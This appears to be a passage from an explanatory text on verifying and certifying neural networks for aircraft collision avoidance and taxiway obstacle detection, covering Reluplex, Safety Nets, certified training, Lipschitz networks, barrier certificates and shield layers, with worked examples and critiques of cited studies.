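Because ACAS X was still under development in 2019 and some of its tables were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, publicly released two simplified systems. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) issues turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS) issues climbs and descents. Their VCAS networks replaced a 1.22 GB table with 103 KB of data and gave the correct advisory 94.9% of the time. This comparison overstates the compression because the networks covered only intruders in level flight, while the table covered 39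 vertical rates. A table for level flight alone would need about 31 MB.

### Proving something about every input

Simulations check a finite number of encounters, but a network accepts any number in a continuous range. Formal verification means proving that a property holds for all of them. Take a network with one input and two units,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose that *x* lies between 0 and 1 and the requirement is that *y* is never negative. For *x* up to 0.5, the second unit gives 0 and *y* = *x*. Above 0.5, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range of *y* is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the requirement holds.

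Nobody could work through a large network by hand like this. Interval arithmetic automates the job by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With *x* in [0, 1], the first unit's output is in [0, 1]. The second unit receives a value in [−0.5, 0.5], so its output is in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the second output from the first gives *y* a lower bound of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1.

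This range is correct, because *y* never leaves it, but it is too wide to prove the requirement. The value −0.5 would need *x* = 0 in the first unit and *x* = 1 in the second, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that both units receive the same *x*. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic can therefore return only "proved" or "don't know".

Splitting the input range at 0.5 helps. For *x* in [0, 0.5], the second unit always gives 0, so *y* is in [0, 0.5]. For *x* in [0.5, 1], the first unit gives values in [0.5, 1] and the second gives values in [0, 0.5], so *y* is in [0, 1]. *y* cannot be negative in either half, which proves the requirement for every real number between 0 and 1.

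The upper limit is still 1 instead of 0.5. More splitting lowers it, since splitting the range above 0.5 into pieces of width *w* gives a computed maximum of 0.5 + *w*. But splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Ten pieces along each of five inputs make 100,000 boxes, and ten pieces for each pixel of even a tiny picture would be infeasible.

### Reluplex and its ten properties

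Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) splits on the state of a unit instead of the input. It searches for a counterexample, which in the worked example would be an *x* between 0 and 1 with *y* below 0. Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLUs, and the standard simplex method solves linear constraints efficiently. Reluplex extends that method by temporarily letting a unit's output differ from the ReLU of its input, then correcting these mismatches one at a time.

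If the same unit keeps needing repair, the program splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is positive and one where it is not. In the example, only the second unit could need this split. One case gives *y* = *x* and the other gives *y* = 0.5. *y* is not negative in either case, so there is no counterexample and the property is proved.

The problem is NP-complete, so the known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. Each ACAS Xu network had 300 ReLUs with two cases each, giving 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Katz and colleagues found that they often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs, because the limits on the other values then determined the remaining cases.

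They checked ten properties on the 45 early ACAS Xu networks:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
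| Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
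| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| Far-away intruder, in a second network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. Reluplex refuted the one about vertical separation by finding an input on which the network contradicted the table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The other property was refuted on 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. In this case the property was wrong, which can easily happen when people write requirements from intuition.

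Even the proved properties are modest. The third covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, approaching almost head-on at a closing speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. The aircraft would meet in less than a second, so a turn at 3 degrees per second would make little difference. The property also allows a turn in either direction. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time.

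Julian and Kochenderfer used verifiers for a more useful proof, that their horizontal and vertical networks were safe as long as the aircraft stayed within assumed limits on turning and acceleration. The verifier computes which advisories the network could give in each region of the input space, and a model of the aircraft gives every state that could follow. Repeating these steps shows whether any sequence of events could end in a near collision. Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed the limits on turning and acceleration until the proof failed. The vertical proof covers only intruders in level flight, and the horizontal proof covers only one speed for each aircraft, but neither requires the network to agree with the table.

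### Verifiers since Reluplex

Most of the improvement since 2017 has come from better bounds. A modern verifier can bound each ReLU's output between two linear functions of *x* instead of two constants. In the worked example, the second unit's output never exceeds *x*/2 for *x* between 0 and 1. Since the first unit outputs *x*, *y* is at least *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2, which proves without any splitting that *y* meets the requirement not to be negative. To bound *y* from above, the verifier can use any line α(*x* − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 as a lower bound on the second unit. Setting α = 0 gives an upper bound of 1 on *y*, while α = 1 gives the exact maximum, 0.5.

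According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), the most effective verifiers combine adjustable lines of this kind with splitting. They can check properties such as robustness to small disturbances on networks with more than a million units, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network, but going beyond a few million is still a challenge. Developers of these tools have compared them in the annual VNN-COMP contest since 2020. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a descendant of Reluplex, verifies convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images.

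A single counterexample doesn't tell an engineer how much of the input space is affected. In the worked example, *y* is at least 0.4 whenever *x* is at least 0.4, which is 60% of the inputs. Finding such regions exactly for a real network is #P-hard, a class of counting problems at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, therefore settle for a statistical answer. They use randomised decision trees to propose boxes in which the property seems to hold, then test each box with

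n = ln δ / ln R

random inputs. If all of them satisfy the property, then with confidence 1 − δ it holds on at least a share R of the box's volume. For 99.9% of the volume at 99.9% confidence, *n* is about 6,900, however large the network is.

This applies the zero-failure calculation from black-box testing to a box in the input space. But if the exceptions make up 0.1% of the box's volume and lie where aircraft usually meet, the failure rate in service could be far higher than 0.1%.

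### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

The proofs above treat the network as a function on real numbers, but an aircraft would run a program that rounds after every operation, usually to 32 bits. Because of rounding, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the output.

Manino and colleagues give the example of *x*/(|*x*| + 1), a function that some networks use in place of a ReLU. A verifier that assumes real-number arithmetic could easily prove that the function never decreases as *x* grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.9374999 at *x* = 15.000003. A difference this small could matter in a collision-avoidance network, because the scores of two advisories are nearly equal around the point where the best advisory changes. Manino and colleagues cite work in which rounding differences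 were large enough to invalidate many proofs.

The verifier's arithmetic can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded numbers for speed, so it regularly checked the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations if the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards increase confidence in the result but don't guarantee that it is correct.

One remedy is to verify the program itself, using tools that account for rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 small programs, from single mathematical functions to complete networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The tools had improved considerably since an earlier version of the test set came out in 2023. For now, though, engineers have to choose between strong proofs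 about an idealised network and weak ones about the program that runs.

### A hybrid controller

A complete table can itself serve as the requirement, in place of ten properties written by hand. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) trained networks to reproduce such a table, and the two selected designs gave the table's advisory 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. The networks agreed with the table less often at short range. Below 5,000 feet, only 15% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", compared with 95% at distances over 10,000 feet, where a program that always gave that answer would match the table 95% of the time.

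Damour and colleagues wanted to find every place where a network could give a wrong advisory. They divided the input space into boxes with table entries at the corners, and for each box they tried to prove that the network never gives an advisory that the table doesn't give there. A fast verifier settled many boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and another exact solver took two days or more for the rest.

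The controller stores the failed boxes and their table entries. In flight, it first checks whether the current state lies in one of these boxes. If so, it uses the stored entry; otherwise, it runs the network. Christensen and colleagues put the stored part of the table at only 162 kB and 39 kB for the two designs.

The proof covers all the points between the table's entries, but it is less strict near the boundaries between advisories. The table gives a single advisory in 87% of the boxes. In the others, the network may give any advisory that occurs in the box. If one corner of a box is "strong left" and another is "strong right", the network may give either one anywhere in the box. This looseness partly explains how a network that disagrees with about 5% of the table can need such a small correction.

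The proof also covers only a small part of the problem. In all 304,000 boxes, the aircraft have already lost vertical separation and are flying at 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues chose these speeds because they are usually, but not always, the worst case. Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same pace, the exact solvers would need eight or nine months.

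*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, arranged the evidence into a structured argument for the aviation standard then in preparation. The argument relies on the table being the specification, so that any remaining disagreement with it is a known error with a stored correction.

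### Safety Nets

In their 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues applied the same idea to HCAS and VCAS, but replaced the proofs with a check of every grid point after training. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the point and the correct advisory. They call the combination of networks and stored corrections a Safety Net.

| System | Grid points | Correct without the stored errors | Networks | Stored errors | Total |
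|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2,151,680 | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 36,481,185 | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.) The percentages correspond to about 7,500 stored errors for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS.

This method avoids several problems described in earlier sections. The researchers trained each network five times and kept the best, which would normally inflate its score, but here the score is exact because the check covers every point. Overfitting is harmless because the networks will never receive a grid point that was missing from the training data. A poor choice of loss function or random seed makes the stored table larger but doesn't change the combined system's answers. A certifier could therefore verify the result while knowing almost nothing about the training.

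A complete check also avoids the gap between proofs and programs, because it runs the actual program, including its rounding. Christensen and colleagues worked on a desktop workstation, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the check on the aircraft's computer. This should be feasible, because running the VCAS Safety Net on all 36 million points takes about half an hour at the speed they measured, and a computer a hundred times slower would need about two days.

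The saving in size is much less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, but that figure is for a larger system whose tables store a score for every advisory, while their Safety Nets return only the best one. A list of the best advisory at each grid point, using one byte per point, would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the Safety Nets and contain no neural network to verify.

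The networks save no storage on either VCAS or HCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. But the plain list would shrink to 17.4 MiB if each byte held two advisories, which is possible because VCAS has only nine. For HCAS, the networks alone are larger than the list.

### Is the generalisation gap zero?

EASA asks applicants for a bound on the generalisation gap. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net's gap is zero by construction, which would be stronger than any statistical bound. They are right on the grid, because the system gives the table's advisory at every grid point. Its error is therefore zero both in development and on any future input that falls on the grid.

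Aircraft can be between grid points, though, so the Safety Net first rounds each measured state to the nearest one. In HCAS, neighbouring distances on the grid are up to 8,000 feet apart and neighbouring bearings are 9 degrees apart. Rounding can therefore shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, this moves the intruder's calculated position about 785 feet sideways, more than the 500 feet that separate a near collision from a miss.

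Whether this is an error depends on the intended function between grid points. If the specification is to use the nearest entry, the Safety Net follows it everywhere and the gap is zero. Julian and colleagues say the original table works this way. But Christensen and colleagues say the original implementations interpolate the scores, and they call their own rounding a deliberate deviation.

Using the nearest entry and interpolating can give different advice. Suppose that "clear of conflict" scores −1 at one grid point and −9 at the next, while "strong left" scores −3 and −2. For an aircraft 40% of the way from the first point to the second, the nearest entry gives "clear of conflict". Interpolation gives −4.2 for "clear of conflict" and −2.6 for "strong left", so it recommends the turn. If interpolation is the specification, the Safety Net is wrong here, and checking the grid points cannot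 reveal the error. Damour and colleagues' boxes at least cover the space between grid points. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous inputs for future work.

A Safety Net that stores only the best advisory, such as "strong left", also cannot be used for two calculations that need scores. ACAS Xu weights the scores of several possible states when its sensors are uncertain, and combines scores when there are several intruders.

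HCAS and VCAS are also much simpler than the certified systems. Both aircraft in this version of HCAS fly at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,000 feet per second. VCAS covers vertical speeds up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000 in the standard. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range would have 1.2 billion points for each part of ACAS Xu, while each of the 40 parts of HCAS has 53,792.

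A plain list would then be too large, so compression could become worthwhile. But if the networks still got 0.35% of the points wrong, each part would have 4.2 million errors to store. At 13 bytes per error, Christensen and colleagues' figure for compact storage in HCAS, 40 such parts would need about 2.2 GB. The flight computer they cite has 512 MB of memory, so the networks would have to be several times more accurate on a harder problem, or the storage much more compact. Christensen and colleagues warn that the sizes they report do not predict those of a certified system.

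### Tasks that have no table

Exhaustive checking requires a grid with few enough points to test them all and a known correct answer at each one. The taxiway camera can produce far too many different pictures to test, and no algorithm computes whether a given picture contains an obstacle. If one did, engineers could certify that algorithm and would need a network only to save memory or time, as they do for ACAS X.

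Proving individual properties is hard for the same reason. "The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" is a simple constraint on one input, but "there is a parked vehicle ahead" does not translate into constraints on pixels. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that formal verification scales poorly and often cannot handle such semantic properties.

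Engineers can still prove local robustness. If a person has labelled a picture "obstacle", a verifier may be able to show that the network gives the same answer for every picture whose pixels differ by no more than a small amount. Developers can even train a network to make such proofs easier, but the proofs still depend on the label. According to the workshop report, researchers usually study small pixel changes within a mathematical limit, whereas cameras must work in rain and fog.

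A designer can sometimes isolate the part of a system that cannot be verified against a complete specification. One network could use camera images to estimate the distance and closing speed of whatever is on the taxiway, and a separate component could use these estimates to decide whether to brake. Engineers could write a complete table for the braking decision and check every entry. The evidence for the first network would still have to come from its data, training and tests, because even a perfect braking table cannot prevent a collision with a vehicle that the network has missed.

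## Training a network so that a property can be proved

The engineers who built the ACAS Xu networks trained them before looking for proofs. For some properties the verifier returned no answer, so the engineers could not prove the network safe even if it was. In *certified training*, developers instead include a verifier's bound in the loss, so that training favours weights for which the proof succeeds.

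### Penalising the worst case in a set

An ordinary loss, loss(*h*(*x*; θ), *c*), scores a network *h* with weights θ on one picture *x* with correct label *c*. Certified training scores a whole set S(*x*) of pictures around *x*. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the aim as

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(h(x′; θ), c) ],

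so the weights have to do well on the worst picture in each set. In most image research, S(*x*) contains every picture whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in *x*.

Finding the exact maximum loss over the set is as hard as verifying the network, so developers approximate it. In adversarial training, a program searches the set for the picture with the highest loss, and the network trains on the picture it finds. The search may miss a worse picture, so the loss it finds can be lower than the maximum. Certified training uses interval arithmetic, or a similar method, to calculate an upper bound on the maximum loss. If this bound is small enough, the property holds for the entire set.

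For a classifier, let *m*ᵢ be the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of class *i*. The certified loss is

L_cert = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Suppose the taxiway camera's network sees a parked vehicle and gives "obstacle" a score of 1.6 and "clear" a score of 0.9. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^−0.7), or 0.40. If every pixel may change by two grey levels, interval arithmetic might put the "obstacle" score between 1.2 and 2.0 and the "clear" score between 0.3 and 1.5. In the worst case "clear" leads by 0.3, so the certified loss is 0.85. Once training has made *m* positive, no permitted change can alter the network's answer to this picture.

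Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the training procedure in detail. In outline, developers do the following:

1. Start with small random weights. Intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, and with ordinary starting weights they can become uselessly wide.
2. Train for a few passes through the data with the ordinary loss L.
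3. Take a batch of pictures, replace each with a box that extends ε in every direction, and propagate the boxes through the network to get bounds on the scores.
4. Calculate κL + (1 − κ)L_cert, where κ sets the balance, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 while raising ε from 0 to its full value and shifting the balance towards L_cert.
6. Continue at the full ε until training ends.
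7. Run a slower, more exact verifier on each test picture, commonly with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

### What a proof can cost

The two-unit network from the collision-avoidance section can show what this kind of training does to accuracy. Give it one adjustable weight:

y = ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The intended function is min(*x*, 0.5), which the network computes exactly when *w* = 1. The requirement is that *y* is never negative for *x* between 0 and 1.

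Interval arithmetic again bounds the two units separately, which gives *y* a lower bound of −0.5*w*. The penalty is max(0, 0.5*w*), which starts at 0.5 and has a slope of 0.5 with respect to *w*. With a step size of 0.5, each training step lowers *w* by 0.25. After four steps *w* is 0, the lower bound is 0, and the proof succeeds. But the network now computes *y* = *x*, so its output at *x* = 1 has moved from the correct 0.5 to 1.

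The original network already met the requirement, but the bound was too loose to prove it, so training replaced a correct function with a wrong one.

Adding an accuracy term to the loss does not solve the problem in this example. The average squared error over the range is (1 − *w*)²/24, so the combined loss is (1 − *w*)²/24 + 0.5λ*w*, where λ is the weight on the penalty. The minimum is at *w* = 1 − 6λ for λ up to 1/6, where *w* reaches 0. With λ = 0.1, the minimum is at *w* = 0.4. The output at *x* = 1 is then 0.8, which is wrong, and the lower bound is −0.2, which does not prove the property.

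A tighter bound would avoid the loss. If the verifier splits the range at 0.5, the lower bound on the upper half is 0.5 − 0.5*w*. This is 0 at *w* = 1, so the penalty vanishes and *w* can stay there. A different network, *y* = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − *x*), would also work. It gives the same answers as the intended function, and interval arithmetic bounds it exactly, between 0 and 0.5. Training could not find this network because it could change only *w*. In larger networks, training has more freedom to find weights that are both accurate and easy to bound.

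According to Melis and colleagues, training with tighter bounds has consistently given worse results than training with plain intervals, possibly because tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise. Researchers therefore mostly train with loose bounds and verify with tight ones.

### Results on photographs

Researchers compare these methods mainly on small pictures. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. TinyImageNet contains pictures of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change to the picture alters the answer.

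| Pictures | Permitted change per pixel value | Source | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.06% | 28.19% |
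| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% |

These are among the best recent results for ReLU networks. SortNet, an older, specialised design, still achieves a higher certified accuracy at 8/255 (40.39%).

Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network against attacks. They then train a "student" of the same design, with a loss that combines the certified loss with a term that pushes the student's output on an attacked picture toward the teacher's output on the original. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher's clean accuracy was 88.67%, and the student's was about 9 points lower. At 8/255, the gap was almost 20 points. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy too, so the gap between the student and an ordinary network is probably larger.

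In return, the student's stability became provable. Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at roughly zero, but they checked only ten pictures for each setting, and the verifier could not decide any of them in the time allowed. A verifier that could decide a fifth of all pictures would still fail on ten in a row about one time in ten. The teacher was not especially fragile, since it withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41% of the pictures, compared with 68.39% for the student. A developer therefore has to choose between a network that seems robust on more pictures and one that can be proved robust on slightly fewer.

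The balance between the terms matters, as in the two-unit example. When Melis and colleagues gradually reduced the weight on the certified loss on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but beyond a certain point many proofs began to fail. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should report the whole range of trade-offs, since a single pair of clean and certified accuracies can make one method look better merely because its developers preferred a different balance.

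When Kaulen and colleagues searched for such trade-offs systematically, using the same procedure for every method, much of the apparent progress disappeared. At 8/255, the original interval method is still competitive with its successors when properly tuned. Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning settings on the test set so that their results could be compared with earlier work. To measure how much this inflated the results, they also tuned on held-out training pictures, and the trade-offs on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Their figures in the table therefore somewhat overestimate performance on new pictures, though each proof is still valid for its own picture.

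### Limiting sensitivity in every layer

Developers can also build the network so that its output cannot change quickly. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance *d* moves the output by at most L*d*. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), the authors explain how this gives a guarantee almost for free. If distance means the ordinary straight-line distance between pictures, treated as long lists of pixel values, then the answer cannot change within a radius of

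r = (highest score − second-highest score)/(√2·L).

With scores of 1.6 and 0.9 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.49. The network already produces both scores, so the system can calculate the radius for every picture in service without a separate verifier.

The difficulty is keeping L small. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but ten layers that can each double a distance give an L of 1,024, which shrinks the radius to 0.0005. Designers therefore restrict every layer to a constant of 1, for example with matrices that rotate their input without stretching it. These restrictions used to make large networks impractical. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks of this kind with up to two billion weights. On ImageNet, the larger collection of everyday photographs, its best network reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy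 at a radius of 36/255. A separately trained version reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.

On CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training pictures, LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The 81.7% is not directly comparable with the 65.08% in the table, because the radius limits the combined change to all pixels, while the table's 2/255 limits the change to each value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 moves it a distance of about 111/255, three times the radius. At 108/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8%. A radius of 111/255 would cover every change the table permits, so on this stricter comparison LipNeXt's certified accuracy would be slightly below 55.8%.

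The same approach works for networks that label each pixel instead of the whole picture. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) adapts DeepLabV3, a common network for that task, by restricting its layers in this way.

### Barrier certificates

Image certificates cover small neighbourhoods of particular pictures. For a control system, engineers can sometimes prove something about everything the system will ever do. They describe its state by a list of numbers *x*, such as positions and speeds, and its motion by an equation ẋ = *f*(*x*). A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state with these properties:

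- B(*x*) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B(*x*) ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start.
- Wherever B(*x*) = 0, the motion makes B fall: Σ (∂B/∂xᵢ)·fᵢ(x) < 0.

The system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one, because B would have to rise from zero or below to above zero, and the third property prevents that.

One test system, Three Sets, has two variables. The first stays constant, and the second, x₂, grows at a rate equal to its own value. x₂ starts between 2.7 and 3.3, and in every unsafe state it lies between 0.7 and 2.3. The function B = 2.5 − x₂ is a barrier certificate. B is at most −0.2 at the start and at least 0.2 in the unsafe states, and where it equals zero it falls at a rate of 2.5.

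For complicated systems, nobody can write B down directly, so researchers train a neural network to serve as B. Most earlier tools train it on sampled states, run a verifier, and retrain if the verifier finds a violation. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification. It builds on *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024), which extended training from points to zonotopes. Zonotopes are box-like shapes with slanted sides, and they preserve some of the dependence between quantities that intervals lose.

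Their loss has one term for each property:

L = max(0, δ − low(B on unsafe states)) + max(0, high(B on starting states)) + Σⱼ max(0, δ + high(rate of change of B on piece j)).

Here "low" and "high" are guaranteed bounds, and δ is a tiny positive number. In each round, the program bounds B on the unsafe and starting states. It then splits the state space and discards every region where B provably cannot be zero, which leaves pieces that together contain the whole boundary B = 0. It repeats this split every round because the boundary moves whenever the weights change. It then bounds the rate of change of B on each piece, adds up the loss and adjusts the weights. A loss of zero proves that all three properties hold, so training stops.

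Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared their method with FOSSIL and SynNBC, which alternate between training and verification, and with PRoTECT, which constructs polynomial certificates without a neural network. They ran each tool on 13 systems with ten random starts. The table gives average times in seconds, with the success rate in brackets where a tool succeeded only sometimes and a dash where it never did.

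| System | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 |
| Two Barriers | 2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | – | – |
| Peruffo | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| Peruffo | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Peruffo | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 25.6 | 67.8 |
| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 | 5.7 (90%) | – | – |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
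| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

Set-based training was the only method that succeeded every time, and it was the fastest on nine systems. FOSSIL was faster on four, by a factor of 190 on the Exponential system. (FOSSIL also ran on a different and more powerful computer.)

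The evidence that the method works for systems with many variables is weaker than it looks, because the "network" was a single linear layer for every system with more than three variables. Eight of the 13 systems used such a layer, which makes the certificate a flat boundary like the one for Three Sets. The networks with curved boundaries had at most ten hidden units and were used only for systems with two or three variables.

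The researchers also chose the settings for each system separately. In their tests with other settings, the success rate on the Exponential system ranged from 0% to 90%. The proofs are valid however many attempts came before them, but the times in the table don't include the search for good settings.

Here, the network is trained to serve as a proof about a system defined by known equations. If an aircraft's tyres grip less on a wet taxiway than the equations assume, the real aircraft can cross a barrier that the modelled aircraft cannot. To use the method on an aircraft steered by a neural network, engineers would have to include that network in *f* and bound its output too.

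### Rules as penalties and as layers

Some requirements are logical rules. For example, the taxiway network might have two outputs, "obstacle ahead" and "safe to proceed", that must never both be true. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to impose such a rule, which differ in how much they guarantee.

The weakest method turns a rule, such as never reporting both "obstacle ahead" and "safe to proceed", into a penalty. Fuzzy logic replaces "true" and "false" with numbers between 0 and 1, and a simple version multiplies them to express "and". If the network gives "obstacle ahead" a probability of 0.6 and "safe to proceed" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.3. Training lowers the average penalty on the training pictures, but the network can still break the rule on a new one.

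A *shield layer* gives forbidden combinations of outputs a probability of zero. Suppose a rule forbids "obstacle, proceed", and the network gives "obstacle" a probability of 0.6 and "proceed" a probability of 0.5. If the two outputs are independent, the forbidden combination has a probability of 0.3. The layer removes it and divides the probabilities of the other combinations by 0.7, so "obstacle, do not proceed" rises from 0.30 to 0.43. The rule holds for every possible picture, however large the network is, so nobody needs to run a verifier.

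A layer of this kind would also have solved the two-unit example. Passing the output through one more ReLU makes a negative *y* impossible and leaves the correct function with *w* = 1 unchanged. When a requirement concerns only the output, building it into the network is usually easier than training for it. But the shield guarantees only that the output is consistent, so a network that misses a parked vehicle can still report "no obstacle, safe to proceed" without breaking the rule.

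### What a certificate leaves open

Certificates for pictures have the same weakness. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently classifies a vehicle as "clear" may have a large certified radius around its mistake. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the test pictures have labels, but there are no labels in service.

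Like proofs about finished networks, all of these methods also work only for requirements that can be written in mathematics. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* lists "open-set robustness", meaning guarantees that extend to threats absent from training, as a need rather than an available technique. For the taxiway camera, certified training could provide evidence towards EASA's robustness objectives, for instance against sensor noise, but it would not show that the network recognises vehicles.

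Scale is also a limitation, though network size is no longer the only obstacle. LipNeXt has two billion weights, but it cannot certify a correct answer for more than half of the ImageNet test pictures, even at its smaller radius. The networks by Melis and colleagues have seven layers and work on tiny photographs. Verifying networks after training is also slow. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected networks for one method and one setting on CIFAR-10, although a shorter time limit per picture cut this to 208 hours without changing the trade-offs.

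### Verifying only the critical parts

Some new designs for vehicles and drones include foundation models that interpret pictures and text together. The proposal *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026), which grew out of a research seminar, argues against trying to prove such a model correct as a whole. It recommends verifying the parts of the system for which engineers can state a precise requirement and check it independently.

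The proposal depends on a "symbolic world model", an explicit description of the surroundings that other software can read. On a taxiway, the foundation model might turn a picture into an entry such as "vehicle, 40 metres ahead, stationary, position accurate to 2 metres". A contract would state the conditions under which the entry should be reliable, such as daylight and a clean lens, and what the entry should then guarantee. Engineers could prove that the software converts picture coordinates to metres correctly, and that the braking logic stops the aircraft in time for every entry that satisfies the contract. When the conditions fail, the model should output "unknown" instead of an estimate, and a monitor could then switch control to a simpler, verified controller.

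Zheng and colleagues don't rule out verifying neural networks. They cite an emergency braking system in which researchers verified a trained controller together with a model of the vehicle. A small controller of that sort is a more realistic target for the methods above than a billion-weight network, and a much better candidate for certified training than the model that interprets the pictures.

The proposal is a research agenda and includes no experiment on a complete system. Its proofs would also depend on the contract being true, so they could not make up for a vehicle that the foundation model misses, just as the complete braking table could not. Zheng and colleagues suggest statistical error bounds for this part of the contract, but these again hold only if the test pictures resemble those the aircraft will encounter.

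## Pedestrian detection in cars: arguing from the training record to safety

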